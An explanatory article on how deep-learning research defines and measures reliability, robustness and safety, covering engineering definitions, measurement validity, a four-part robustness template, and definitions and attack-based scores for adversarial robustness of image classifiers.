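# Reliable, robust, safe: how deep-learning research defines and measures the three words

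## Three words and the steps from a word to a score

Deep-learning papers often report that a model is reliable, robust or safe. The words come from engineering, where standards bodies defined them decades ago. In deep learning, each word now refers to several measurements, so "robust" can mean different things in two papers about the same model.

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes a training algorithm that builds the model by analysing data, without explicit programming. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. By 2018, a large network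 had hundreds of millions of weights. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of how engineers check neural networks for use in cars, points out that the car industry's safety standard calls for source code reviews, which are no use for a network because its behaviour comes from its weights. Claims about a network therefore depend heavily on tests.

A classifier is a model that puts each input into one of a fixed list of categories, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Its accuracy is the share of examples it gets right on a test set, a group of examples with known answers that researchers kept out of training. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to carry out tasks in several steps. A benchmark is a fixed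 set of test items with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same test.

### The engineering definitions

The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines reliability as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. If a pump has a reliability of 0.99 over 1,000 hours, about one in a hundred such pumps fails within that time. Because the definition includes the conditions, the same pump has a different reliability under a heavier load or with poorer maintenance. The interval can also be a number of operating cycles or a distance travelled. In a companion entry, the same word means the ability to work without failure, so readers have to tell from context which meaning is intended. Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, found about 40 definitions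 of reliability across IEC standards, not all of them equivalent.

The standard vocabulary of software engineering defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly when it receives invalid inputs or works under stressful conditions. Ladkin points out that, because this definition makes robustness a matter of degree, the proper question is how robust a system is, and "is it robust?" has at most a derivative meaning. He also distinguishes invalid input from mistaken input. If a nurse measures a temperature of 38°C and types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid, since a living person can have that temperature. An entry of −30 is invalid. The programmer sets the range of valid input, so a reading of 34 is invalid in a database that accepts 35 to 38 but valid in one that accepts 33 to 40.

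This definition applies poorly to deep learning. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, so a blurred X-ray or a photograph of a cat is valid input in Ladkin's sense. Researchers want to know whether the answer is still right, and the software definition was not written to cover that. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), from a reference work on systems engineering, gives the software definition alongside two broader ones about withstanding outside demands or adverse conditions. Reviews of machine-learning papers have counted more meanings again.

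Ladkin wrote in response to *Bates v Post Office*, an English civil case about an accounting system called Horizon. Some of the people who ran Post Office branches had been convicted of crimes based on Horizon's records. Counsel for the Post Office argued that Horizon was robust, meaning that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that other measures kept the risk of lasting errors in branch accounts very low. Ladkin thinks this is closer to reliability, with a backup for failures, than to what an engineer would call robustness.

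Safety has the most settled definition of the three. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that society, with its current values, accepts in a given context. The guide's first edition used the phrase "unacceptable risk of harm", which means the same. Because some risk always remains, the 2014 guide advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no information, since readers take it as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example. The guide's definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment, while Borg and colleagues work with a definition of safety that covers only harm to people's health.

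A system can have one of these properties without another. A lift stuck at the ground floor with its doors open is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it can't carry passengers. A drug pump can deliver exactly the dose on its dial for years and still kill a patient if the dial can be set to a lethal dose.

### From a word to a score

Robustness is a construct, a property that a test is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly. Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with constructs such as democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted a scheme from political science to the testing of AI systems, with four levels between a word and a number.

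The background concept is the full range of meanings people give the word. A team chooses from it a systematized concept, an explicit definition of which observable facts count and how they combine. The measurement instrument is the procedure for applying that definition, including the annotators' instructions, the scoring rule and the averaging method. Applying the instrument to data produces a score. In Wallach and colleagues' example, the background concept is text that demeans social groups. Their systematized concept counts particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, and adds up the counts. The choice of who does the counting (linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) is part of designing the instrument.

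Researchers can make different choices at each level. Suppose teams in Lisbon and Oslo test the same classifier, which sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia, and both publish that it is robust.

The two teams may already differ over the background concept. The Lisbon team works with radiographers and is thinking of moving patients and old machines. The Oslo team comes from computer security and is thinking of someone who alters an image file to win an insurance payout. Both uses of the word are ordinary, and neither team's result is much evidence for or against the other's claim.

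Even if they agree that the subject is blur from movement, they still need a systematized concept. Lisbon calls a classifier robust if it is right on blurred images, and Oslo if it gives the same answer on the blurred image as on the sharp one. Suppose both test a classifier on a sharp and a blurred image of each of 100 patients. The classifier is right about 80 patients on the sharp images. Blur changes 10 of those right answers to wrong ones and 5 of the 20 wrong answers to right ones. Lisbon counts the 75 right answers on the blurred images and reports 75%. Oslo counts the 85 unchanged answers and reports 85%, which includes 15 patients whom the classifier got wrong both times.

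Even if Oslo adopts Lisbon's definition, their instruments can still differ. Lisbon blurs sharp images with a software filter and takes one radiologist's reading as the truth. Oslo collects images that radiographers rejected because the patient moved, and takes the majority view of three radiologists. A filter blurs the whole image evenly, but a patient's breathing does not, so the scores will probably differ. Oslo's images are closer to those seen in hospitals, but Lisbon's are cheaper and easier for others to reproduce.

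Two teams using the same instrument can still get different scores. If the classifier is right on 75% of such images in the long run, its score on a test of 100 of them will fall between about 67% and 83% in 95% of tests. One team could therefore report 70% and the other 80% by chance alone. If the teams' images came from different hospitals, the gap could be wider, and chance would no longer be the only cause.

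An operational definition states which measurement decides whether a word applies, such as "Robust means right on at least 70% of images blurred with this filter." Such a definition may be poor, but its meaning is clear. Wallach and colleagues want the systematized concept written out separately, before the instrument, partly so that people who cannot read the code can object to it. For example, a radiologist with no view on the blur filter's settings may still have a strong view on whether a wrong answer that stays the same under blurring should count as a success.

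Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping in language models gave crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have decided differently. The habit seems to be common. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an audit of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or on none. Wallach and colleagues have heard the objection that existing tests more or less work and everybody uses them. They answer that "more or less" isn't good enough once people deploy the systems. That answer is persuasive for a language model that talks to the public, but for an X-ray classifier with a narrow job, the scheme may require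 only a paragraph of definition.

### Reliable instruments and valid ones

"Reliable" can also describe a test rather than the model being tested, and this use is easy to confuse with the engineering one. A chapter on school examinations from the National Academies Press calls a test highly reliable if it gives a student very similar scores on two occasions. This is instrument reliability, and it does not depend on how good the model is. A classifier that is right half the time is an unreliable product, but a reliable test will score it at 50% on both Monday and Tuesday. Conversely, a model may give the same correct answers every day and still get different scores because a careless marker grades them inconsistently.

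Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the point with a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, averaging many measurements brings the result as close to the truth as anyone likes. Heights on dating websites behave differently: men and women both overstate theirs, men by more, and no amount of averaging removes that. Splitting the error into two parts gives

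score = true value + systematic error + random error

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity, which is whether a score reflects what it is meant to measure. Repeating a test exposes random error but leaves systematic error unchanged.

Jacobs and Wallach describe an unreliable score. A statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' progress gave a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. An error is harder to notice when the score is steady. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. That agent would pass the same tasks again under a fixed scoring rule.

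When people or language models do the marking, researchers usually check it by measuring how often the markers agree. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two markers each label 90% of responses "safe" at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two fixed markers, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the markers in this example agreed on 91% of the responses, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing agents, 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban picked the papers to cover known types of failure, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole field. A benchmark that scores by a fixed rule also has no second marker, so it has no agreement to report.

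High agreement between markers would not show that a benchmark measures the right thing. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, and Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model was used. Markers could agree on every one of those conversations and still be grading behaviour that real customers would never have prompted. Chehbouni and colleagues find the same imbalance in research on language models as judges, where most studies check whether the judge is consistent and few check whether it judges the right thing.

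Construct validity is how well a score reflects the property it is named after. No single calculation establishes it. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it, which apply to the Lisbon team's blur score as follows.

| Kind of validity | Question for the blur score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible to a radiologist? |
| Content | Does the filter cover the kinds of blur that matter, and nothing irrelevant? |
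| Convergent | Do classifiers rank the same way on an established test with real movement blur? |
| Discriminant | Does the score tell us about blur, or mostly repeat accuracy on sharp images? |
| Predictive | Do classifiers with low scores make more errors on moving patients in hospital? |
| Hypothesis | Does the score fall as the blur gets heavier, as it should? |
| Consequential | What happens once hospitals buy by this score and vendors train on this filter? |

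The common practice of checking a model only against a labelled dataset would have missed the problem in a medical case that Jacobs and Wallach describe. American health systems used models to choose patients for extra care, and many of these models predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Of the patients one such model selected, only 18% were Black. Even if its cost predictions had been accurate on every test set, the selection would have been just as wrong.

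Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which a team can argue for but never conclusively prove. Validity also depends on the setting, and Wallach and colleagues ask for new evidence whenever an instrument is put to a new use. For example, a blur score that Lisbon had checked thoroughly on adults would need checking again before anyone relied on it for children, who move more.

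## Robustness as stability of something against something

The Lisbon and Oslo teams could both call their X-ray classifier robust because the word doesn't specify what must stay stable. The Lisbon team cared about the share of right answers, and the Oslo team cared about whether each answer stayed the same. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a paper in a philosophy journal, proposes a definition in which "the model is robust" is short for a statement with four parts, including what must stay stable.

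### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The target is what has to stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the modifier is what varies, such as the sharpness of the images. People usually leave out the modifier in everyday speech. They call a coffee machine robust, for example, if it generally keeps working. Freiesleben and Grote think such a claim is too vague to test.

The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that a robustness claim covers. Enough blur makes any X-ray unreadable, so a claim of robustness to blur needs a stated limit. The tolerance is the largest change in the target that still counts as stable. Freiesleben and Grote would set it lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

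Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d measures how far apart two values of the target are, for example the percentage points between two accuracies. The expression do(M = m), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than selecting cases where it was already m. Patients who cannot hold still may be sicker than average, so accuracy on naturally blurred X-rays may reflect differences between patients as well as the blur. Blurring sharp X-rays and comparing accuracy before and after isolates the effect of the blur, because the patients are the same. The target would have to stay stable under every change in the domain, including changes nobody carries out.

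The words "for every m" make the definition strict. Suppose a hospital has ten X-ray machines, and the classifier does badly on one that serves one patient in 500. This barely lowers accuracy over all patients, but accuracy is still not robust to the choice of machine. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this strictness with estimates of uncertainty, which give less weight to unlikely scenarios.

Other sciences have similar templates. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) adapts one by Alderson and Doyle, in which parts such as the property, the system and the set of perturbations are in square brackets for the researcher to fill in. Until they are filled in, "Are bacteria robust?" has no definite answer. In biology, *Degeneracy* (2009) reports "surprising agreement" behind the many definitions, which treat robustness as the insensitivity of some function to a set of conditions.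 Freiesleben and Grote's version differs from these in its causal reading and its numerical tolerance.

### Three claims about one classifier

The classifier from the Lisbon and Oslo example classified 80% of patients correctly on sharp images and 75% on blurred ones, and blur changed 15% of its answers. Assume a much larger test gave the same percentages, so chance matters little. Suppose the hospital also tries the classifier on a portable bedside machine, where it is right 62% of the time.

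| Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance | Largest change found | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Blur | Filter settings 1 to 3 | 5 points | 5 points (80% to 75%) | Yes |
| Individual answers | Blur | Filter settings 1 to 3 | 10% of answers change | 15% of answers change | No |
| Accuracy | X-ray machine | The hospital's fixed and portable machines | 5 points | 18 points (80% to 62%) | No |

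Of the full statements in the rows, only the one about accuracy under blur is true, but a vendor could shorten any of them to "the model is robust". The individual answers are less stable than the accuracy because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out in the accuracy. The failure on the portable machine may be unrelated to image quality. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model that relied on incidental details, such as hooks at the edges of the images, and such a model is likely to make errors in hospitals where those details differ.

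The "yes" in the table also depends on the chosen tolerance and domain. It becomes "no" for the same classifier if the hospital lowers the tolerance to 3 points or extends the domain to a heavier filter setting, where accuracy is 68%. A vendor who wanted a "yes" for the portable machine could get one by setting the tolerance at 20 points.

Because d is a distance, the formula counts improvements as well as declines. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% on a new machine would exceed a 5-point tolerance. Most hospitals would want to count only declines, so they would need to replace d with a one-sided measure.

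A stable model can still be a poor one. Suppose classifier A's accuracy falls from 95% on sharp images to 85% on blurred ones, while classifier B's falls from 70% to 68%. If a robust classifier may lose at most 5 points, only B is robust. But A is still right far more often on blurred images, so it is the better choice for a hospital where many patients move during imaging.

Freiesleben and Grote say that good performance under training conditions is necessary for robustness, and that for a model without it "robustness is the least of its problems". But the formula doesn't include this condition. A classifier that answers "no pneumonia" for every patient satisfies the formula because its answers never change. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), which covers methods for wireless communication, includes the condition in its definition by requiring a robust method to also have a small error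 on data like its training data. This definition seems better for anyone comparing products.

### What the reviews counted

Three reviews have tried to classify how researchers use the word "robustness". *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers its meanings most systematically. Their search found 8,585 records, and they included 274. From these they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and concept of robustness. One paper could supply several combinations, so the percentages below are not shares of papers.

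Balendran and colleagues grouped what they found into eight concepts:

| Robustness to | Example from the review |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Images that are rotated, blurred or compressed |
| Missing data | Some of a patient's measurements are absent |
| Label noise | Records of treatment stand in for diagnoses in the training data |
| Imbalanced data | Only 11% of the COVID-19 patients in a dataset died |
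| Feature extraction and selection | Features computed from ultrasound images under different contrast settings |
| Model specification and learning | Different settings for the training procedure |
| External data and domain shift | Other scanners, age groups or types of admission |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an image or a clinical note to change the prediction |

Input perturbations were the most common concern, at 27% of combinations, and imbalanced data the least common, at 3%. Adversarial attacks came up only with deep learning, where they made up 15% of combinations. Balendran and colleagues explain that these attacks keep the data looking the same to a person, which is easier to do with an image than with a table of blood results. Missing data was mainly a concern for clinical records, where gaps are normal. The meaning of "robust" therefore depends partly on the kind of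 data a researcher uses.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the eight concepts are mostly eight kinds of modifier. The target is usually the model's performance, but in the ultrasound example it is the features, which must stay the same when the contrast changes. Counting by target would have given a different number. Balendran and colleagues say that other choices could have produced a different classification. They also left out papers whose notion of robustness was vague, so we cannot learn from their review how often authors use the word without a definite meaning.

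In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) looked for work on natural changes to images, such as noise or bad weather. Formal definitions were "largely absent" from the 53 studies they included. Nearly half of the studies they excluded dealt only with adversarial attacks, although none of their search terms referred to attacks. Someone who searches this literature for "robust" will thus find many studies of attacks, even though they may be looking for work on natural changes. Research on attacks does at least set precise limits on the size of the change.

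The measures that Drenkow and colleagues counted also fit the four-part definition imperfectly. Among the image classification studies, 28 used plain accuracy, and 7 used mean corruption error, which combines errors over many kinds of damage to an image. Accuracy on damaged images is a level of performance, so readers can work out the change in performance only if the study also reports accuracy on clean images. An average over kinds of damage can stay steady while performance on one kind collapses, but the definition requires stability "for every m". Such an average fits the definition only if the whole mixture of damage counts as a single change to the images.

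Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) made the broadest survey, *A.I. Robustness*. They collected about 100,000 records, cut them to 35,800 by removing duplicates and older papers, and eventually summarised 380. They excluded papers that needed specialist knowledge of a field such as healthcare, so their survey complements the medical one. They call the notion of robustness "ill-defined" and found two main branches, adversarial and natural, with generalization as a third term that authors use in overlapping ways.

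In the general definition that Tocchetti and colleagues take from the literature, a model is robust if its performance is insensitive to errors in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yet both of their main branches of robustness concern changes to the input. They also found that "performance" could mean accuracy, precision, running time or robustness itself. Defining robustness as stable performance is circular if "performance" means robustness, and otherwise doesn't specify which measure should stay stable.

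The literature searches for all three reviews ended in March 2023 or earlier, so the reviews cover little about large language models. In October 2024, Balendran and colleagues looked for healthcare studies on the robustness of foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) and found two.

### One meaning or a bundle

Freiesleben and Grote argue that the different kinds of robustness each have a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. This is their answer to the objection, which these reviews could seem to support, that robustness is a label for unrelated things. When an attacker alters an image, the modifier is the set of inputs the model receives, and the domain is the set of changes the attacker can make to them. The modifier is the same when people change their behaviour in response to a model, for example by making small transactions to raise a credit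 score. In research on explanations, the target may be a heat map that marks the parts of an X-ray that led to a diagnosis.

The template works even when definitions conflict. Drenkow and colleagues reserve non-adversarial robustness for conditions that are rare but possible where the model is used. They include snow on a street sign in Egypt, but treat moving the model to another country separately, as a distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote count both as robustness. Either team could state its claim in the other's terms, with weather as the modifier in one case and country in the other. Their remaining disagreement would be mostly about what to call robustness.

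Robustness in complex systems is harder to fit into the four-part definition. *Measuring complexity* (2019) puts two abilities under the "umbrella" of robustness: keeping a structure or function during a disturbance, and recovering it afterwards. A power grid that goes dark for a minute and then restarts has only the second ability. The four-part definition can describe this if the target is the state of the grid an hour later, but then the meaning of "robust" depends mostly on when the grid is measured. This matters little for an image classifier with fixed weights, because a blurred image doesn't change the classifier and so leaves it nothing to recover from.

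The reply correctly explains what the word means, but it does not show that the different kinds of robustness have a common cause, or that a model with one kind is likely to have another. "Waterproof" and "fireproof" also share a form, yet a waterproof coat may burn easily. Drenkow and colleagues describe a network whose first layers imitate the early stages of primate vision. Removing its filters for fine detail made it better on naturally damaged images and worse against adversarial attacks. The sceptic's description is more accurate for someone who has to test or repair a model.

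Some researchers still hope to unify the different kinds of robustness. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) bases a mathematical theory on the ways a perturbation can move an input out of the state in which the model's task result holds, but it still ends up with several "linked but non-identical robustness phenomena". Others use the four-part definition simply as a common vocabulary. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026), for example, adopts it and treats adversarial attacks as artificial distribution shifts.

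### Robustness and generalization

Freiesleben and Grote rightly reject another objection, that robustness is just generalization under a different name. In the standard sense, a model generalizes if it makes few errors on new examples drawn in the same way as its training data. They answer that this describes an unchanging environment, whereas robustness concerns what happens when the environment changes. For example, a classifier can be very accurate on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data but useless for patients in the next town.

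The objection is stronger if generalization includes data from a different distribution, as it often does. In their review, Balendran and colleagues count studies that test a medical model at an outside hospital as work on robustness, and they note that such tests also address generalizability. Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons for keeping robustness and generalization separate.

Freiesleben and Grote say that out-of-distribution generalization has no agreed conditions for success, since nobody has specified which new distribution the model must handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. This reason is weak because robustness had no such conditions either until they supplied a domain and a tolerance, and anyone could do the same for generalization.

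Their argument about the target of robustness, meaning the thing that should stay stable, is better. Generalization is always about performance, but robustness can also be about a model's explanations. A patient may want to know whether the explanation of a diagnosis would stay the same if the image changed slightly, which is a different question from how often the model is right.

They also argue that robustness is a causal notion. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 15 points between two hospitals that differ in their machines, their patients and their habits of writing on X-rays. This comparison shows only that the model generalizes poorly to the new hospital. Imaging the same patients on both machines would show how much of the fall is due to the machine, and therefore whether adding images from the new hospital's machine to the training data is likely to help. Many published tests of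 robustness lack this advantage because they only compare two datasets.

A related reply concerns extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote point out that this relation can change. For example, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but became less common with the variants of 2022. A model that relied on them could fail on patients whose symptoms all appeared in its training data.

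On balance, when the target is performance and the modifier is the data, the two words differ more in emphasis than in substance. The case for a separate concept depends on the other targets and on the causal reading.

### What the definition excludes

Freiesleben and Grote place two limits on which modifiers can be paired with a target. The modifier must come before the target in the chain from problem to data to model to use. Nobody can sensibly claim that training labels are robust to the choice of heat-map software, because that choice comes later and cannot affect them. The modifier should also be a cause of the target. A classifier's accuracy on stored files doesn't depend on the colour of the hospital's walls, so calling it robust to repainting is true but trivial. Such claims still satisfy the definition, so readers have to apply this second limit themselves.

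Freiesleben and Grote also say that unlimited domains make little sense, because for any model there is some set of data on which its performance drops. For the X-ray classifier, swapping every label creates such a set and turns 80% accuracy into 20%. This counts against any promise of stable performance "under any circumstances", a phrase that *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) attributes to an existing standard on neural networks.

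The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but it is compatible with Ladkin's point that robustness in software is a matter of degree. A team can fix the tolerance at 5 points and report the heaviest blur at which the claim still holds, or fix the blur and report the smallest tolerance that would make the claim true. Either number measures the degree of robustness and is more useful than a yes alone.

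The definition also does not imply that robustness is good. Freiesleben and Grote mention research on saliency maps, the heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a model used. Some of these maps hardly depended on the details of the model they were meant to explain, which made them robust to a change of model but poor explanations.

The definition mainly excludes robustness claims that don't specify what is stable or what it is stable against. It doesn't determine whether a 5-point tolerance is right for pneumonia, or whether blur matters more than the choice of machine. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, it is a template for a systematized concept, and the team still has to fill in the template and then build a measurement instrument.

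Working definitions often specify part of this scheme. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes to its input data. This specifies the target and the kind of modifier but leaves the domain and tolerance to each user. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines robustness more broadly, to cover consistent performance, reliability and intended behaviour, including accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness, under variations in inputs, contexts or data. A reader told only that a model was not robust in this sense would not know whether it had started to get facts wrong or had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

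## Robustness to the worst nearby input

The Oslo team worried about someone who alters an X-ray file to win an insurance payout. That person starts with an image the classifier gets right and looks for a slightly different copy that it gets wrong. Researchers call the copy an adversarial example, and a classifier is adversarially robust if no such copy exists within a stated distance of the original. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) report that for a great many networks the change can be too small to see on a display. They call the search an "attack", although the mathematics doesn't require intent. Such small changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance.

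### Distance and size

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. To decide which copies are nearby, researchers combine the differences between two lists into a single distance, usually with a norm, which is a standard measure of the size of a list of numbers. The L∞ norm takes the largest difference. The L2 norm squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If three numbers change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the L∞ distance is 0.2 and the L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.

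The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance that the test allows. In Brau and colleagues' definition, a classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

Like the four-part definition in the previous section, this one has to hold for every change in the domain, so one failure among billions of changed copies of an input violates it.

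### Three ways to count a successful attack

The formula above compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original, but other papers compare the answer on the altered input with the true answer. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature into three main types. Below, h(x) is the classifier's answer and c(x) is the true one.

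| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The answer changes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer is wrong about the original input |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong about the altered input |

A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true answer is "positive" above 0.3 and "negative" otherwise. The input is 0.5 and an attacker can change it by up to 0.4, to any number from 0.1 to 0.9.

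| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (boundary at 0.3) | Fails: "positive" at 0.5, "negative" at 0.2 | Fails: "negative" at 0.2, but 0.5 is positive | Passes: right everywhere |
| Always "negative" | Passes: the answer never changes | Fails: 0.5 is positive | Fails: wrong at 0.5 |

The perfect classifier fails two of the tests because the allowed change is large enough to change the correct answer. If the allowed change shrinks to 0.1, the attacker can only reach numbers from 0.4 to 0.6, which are all positive. The perfect classifier then passes all three tests, while a classifier with its boundary at 0.45 fails all three. According to Diochnos and colleagues, the definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and small changes don't change the correct answer. Both conditions are reasonable for a correctly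 classified photograph with a change that nobody can see.

Where the conditions fail, the definitions can give very different numbers. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, with each feature present or absent at random. Suppose the true rule lists 2 features and the classifier's rule lists 20. By their formulas, an attacker needs about 10 changes on average to alter the classifier's answer, but at most 3 to make it wrong. A typical input lacks about half of the 20 features, so the classifier says "no" until all the missing ones are added. Adding whichever of the 2 true features are missing makes "yes" the right answer, but the classifier still says "no". Prediction change therefore greatly overstates this classifier's robustness.

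Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that a successful attack causes a mistake. But this definition requires the true answer for every altered input, which nobody has for billions of altered X-rays. In practice, researchers choose a small ε, assume that the true answer stays the same, and use one of the other two definitions as an approximation.

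Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) also defend the prediction-change definition in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*. They assume that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is as robust as possible. They then show how to combine the two properties. If a classifier is right on 80% of inputs, and random alterations change its answer 10% of the time and the true answer 2% of the time, it is right on at least 80 − 10 − 2 = 68% of altered inputs. Treating the properties separately is a sound way to organise research, but a buyer who sees only the robustness score could choose a classifier that gives every input the same answer.

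### Definitions based on the network's scores

A network usually gives each category a score and answers with the highest-scoring category. Some definitions of robustness limit how much the scores may change. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions implicit in different training methods. Each must hold for every x′ within ε of x.

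| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true category has the highest score at x′ |
| Strong classification robustness | The true category's score at x′ is above a threshold η, such as 0.52 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

Here f(x) is the list of scores, and δ and L are limits that the researcher sets. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L · ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the scores can move by at most 0.2. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it would let the scores jump by 0.2 after an input change of 0.001, where Lipschitz robustness allows only 0.002. If the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness, because no other category can then score higher.

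Neither pair of definitions implies the other. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a network gives a blurry handwritten digit a 51% chance of being a 7. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% may flip the answer to 9 while barely moving the scores, whereas one that raises it to 91% moves the scores a lot but leaves the answer the same. They consider the second case the real failure and advise against the classification definitions where possible. Their advice suits someone who uses the scores, but for a hospital that sees only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a flipped answer matters more than a jump in confidence.

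Controllers don't sort inputs into categories, so only the last two definitions apply to them. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) used a property equivalent to standard robustness in one of its checks and noted that this property is weaker than Lipschitz robustness.

Casadio and colleagues also measured how much the choice of definition affects the result. They trained small networks to recognise items of clothing and used a program called Marabou to prove whether each definition held on each of 200 test images, with ε = 0.1. After ordinary training, classification robustness held on 1.5% of the images and standard robustness on 0.5%. After training with a penalty for breaking the Lipschitz condition, classification robustness held on 34% and standard robustness on 100%. Lipschitz robustness held on none of the images for any network.

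### Scores from attacks

Proofs like these are practical only for small networks, so most papers report a score based on attacks. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that an input is both classified correctly and ε-robust, which amounts to the share of inputs that pass the corrupted-instance test. Researchers estimate it by attacking every image in a test set and counting those the classifier still gets right.

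A simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the network's own mathematics. Its gradient shows, for each number in the image, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. The attack moves every number by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps and keeps the result within ε of the original input. AutoAttack, now the usual test, combines four attacks.

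A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for one defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, all at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
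| Fast gradient sign method | 60.44% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 52.70% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

The network was the same in every row. Someone who tested it only with the fast gradient sign method would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Brau and colleagues describe this as a historical pattern in which researchers propose a defence, show that it withstands known attacks, and later see stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. A robust accuracy reported in an old paper may therefore be too high even if its authors made no mistakes.

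Huang separates two questions that such a score combines: whether an adversarial example exists within the allowed distance, and whether a particular attack can find it. If a network merely makes its gradient hard to follow, the attack may fail even though adversarial examples exist within that distance.

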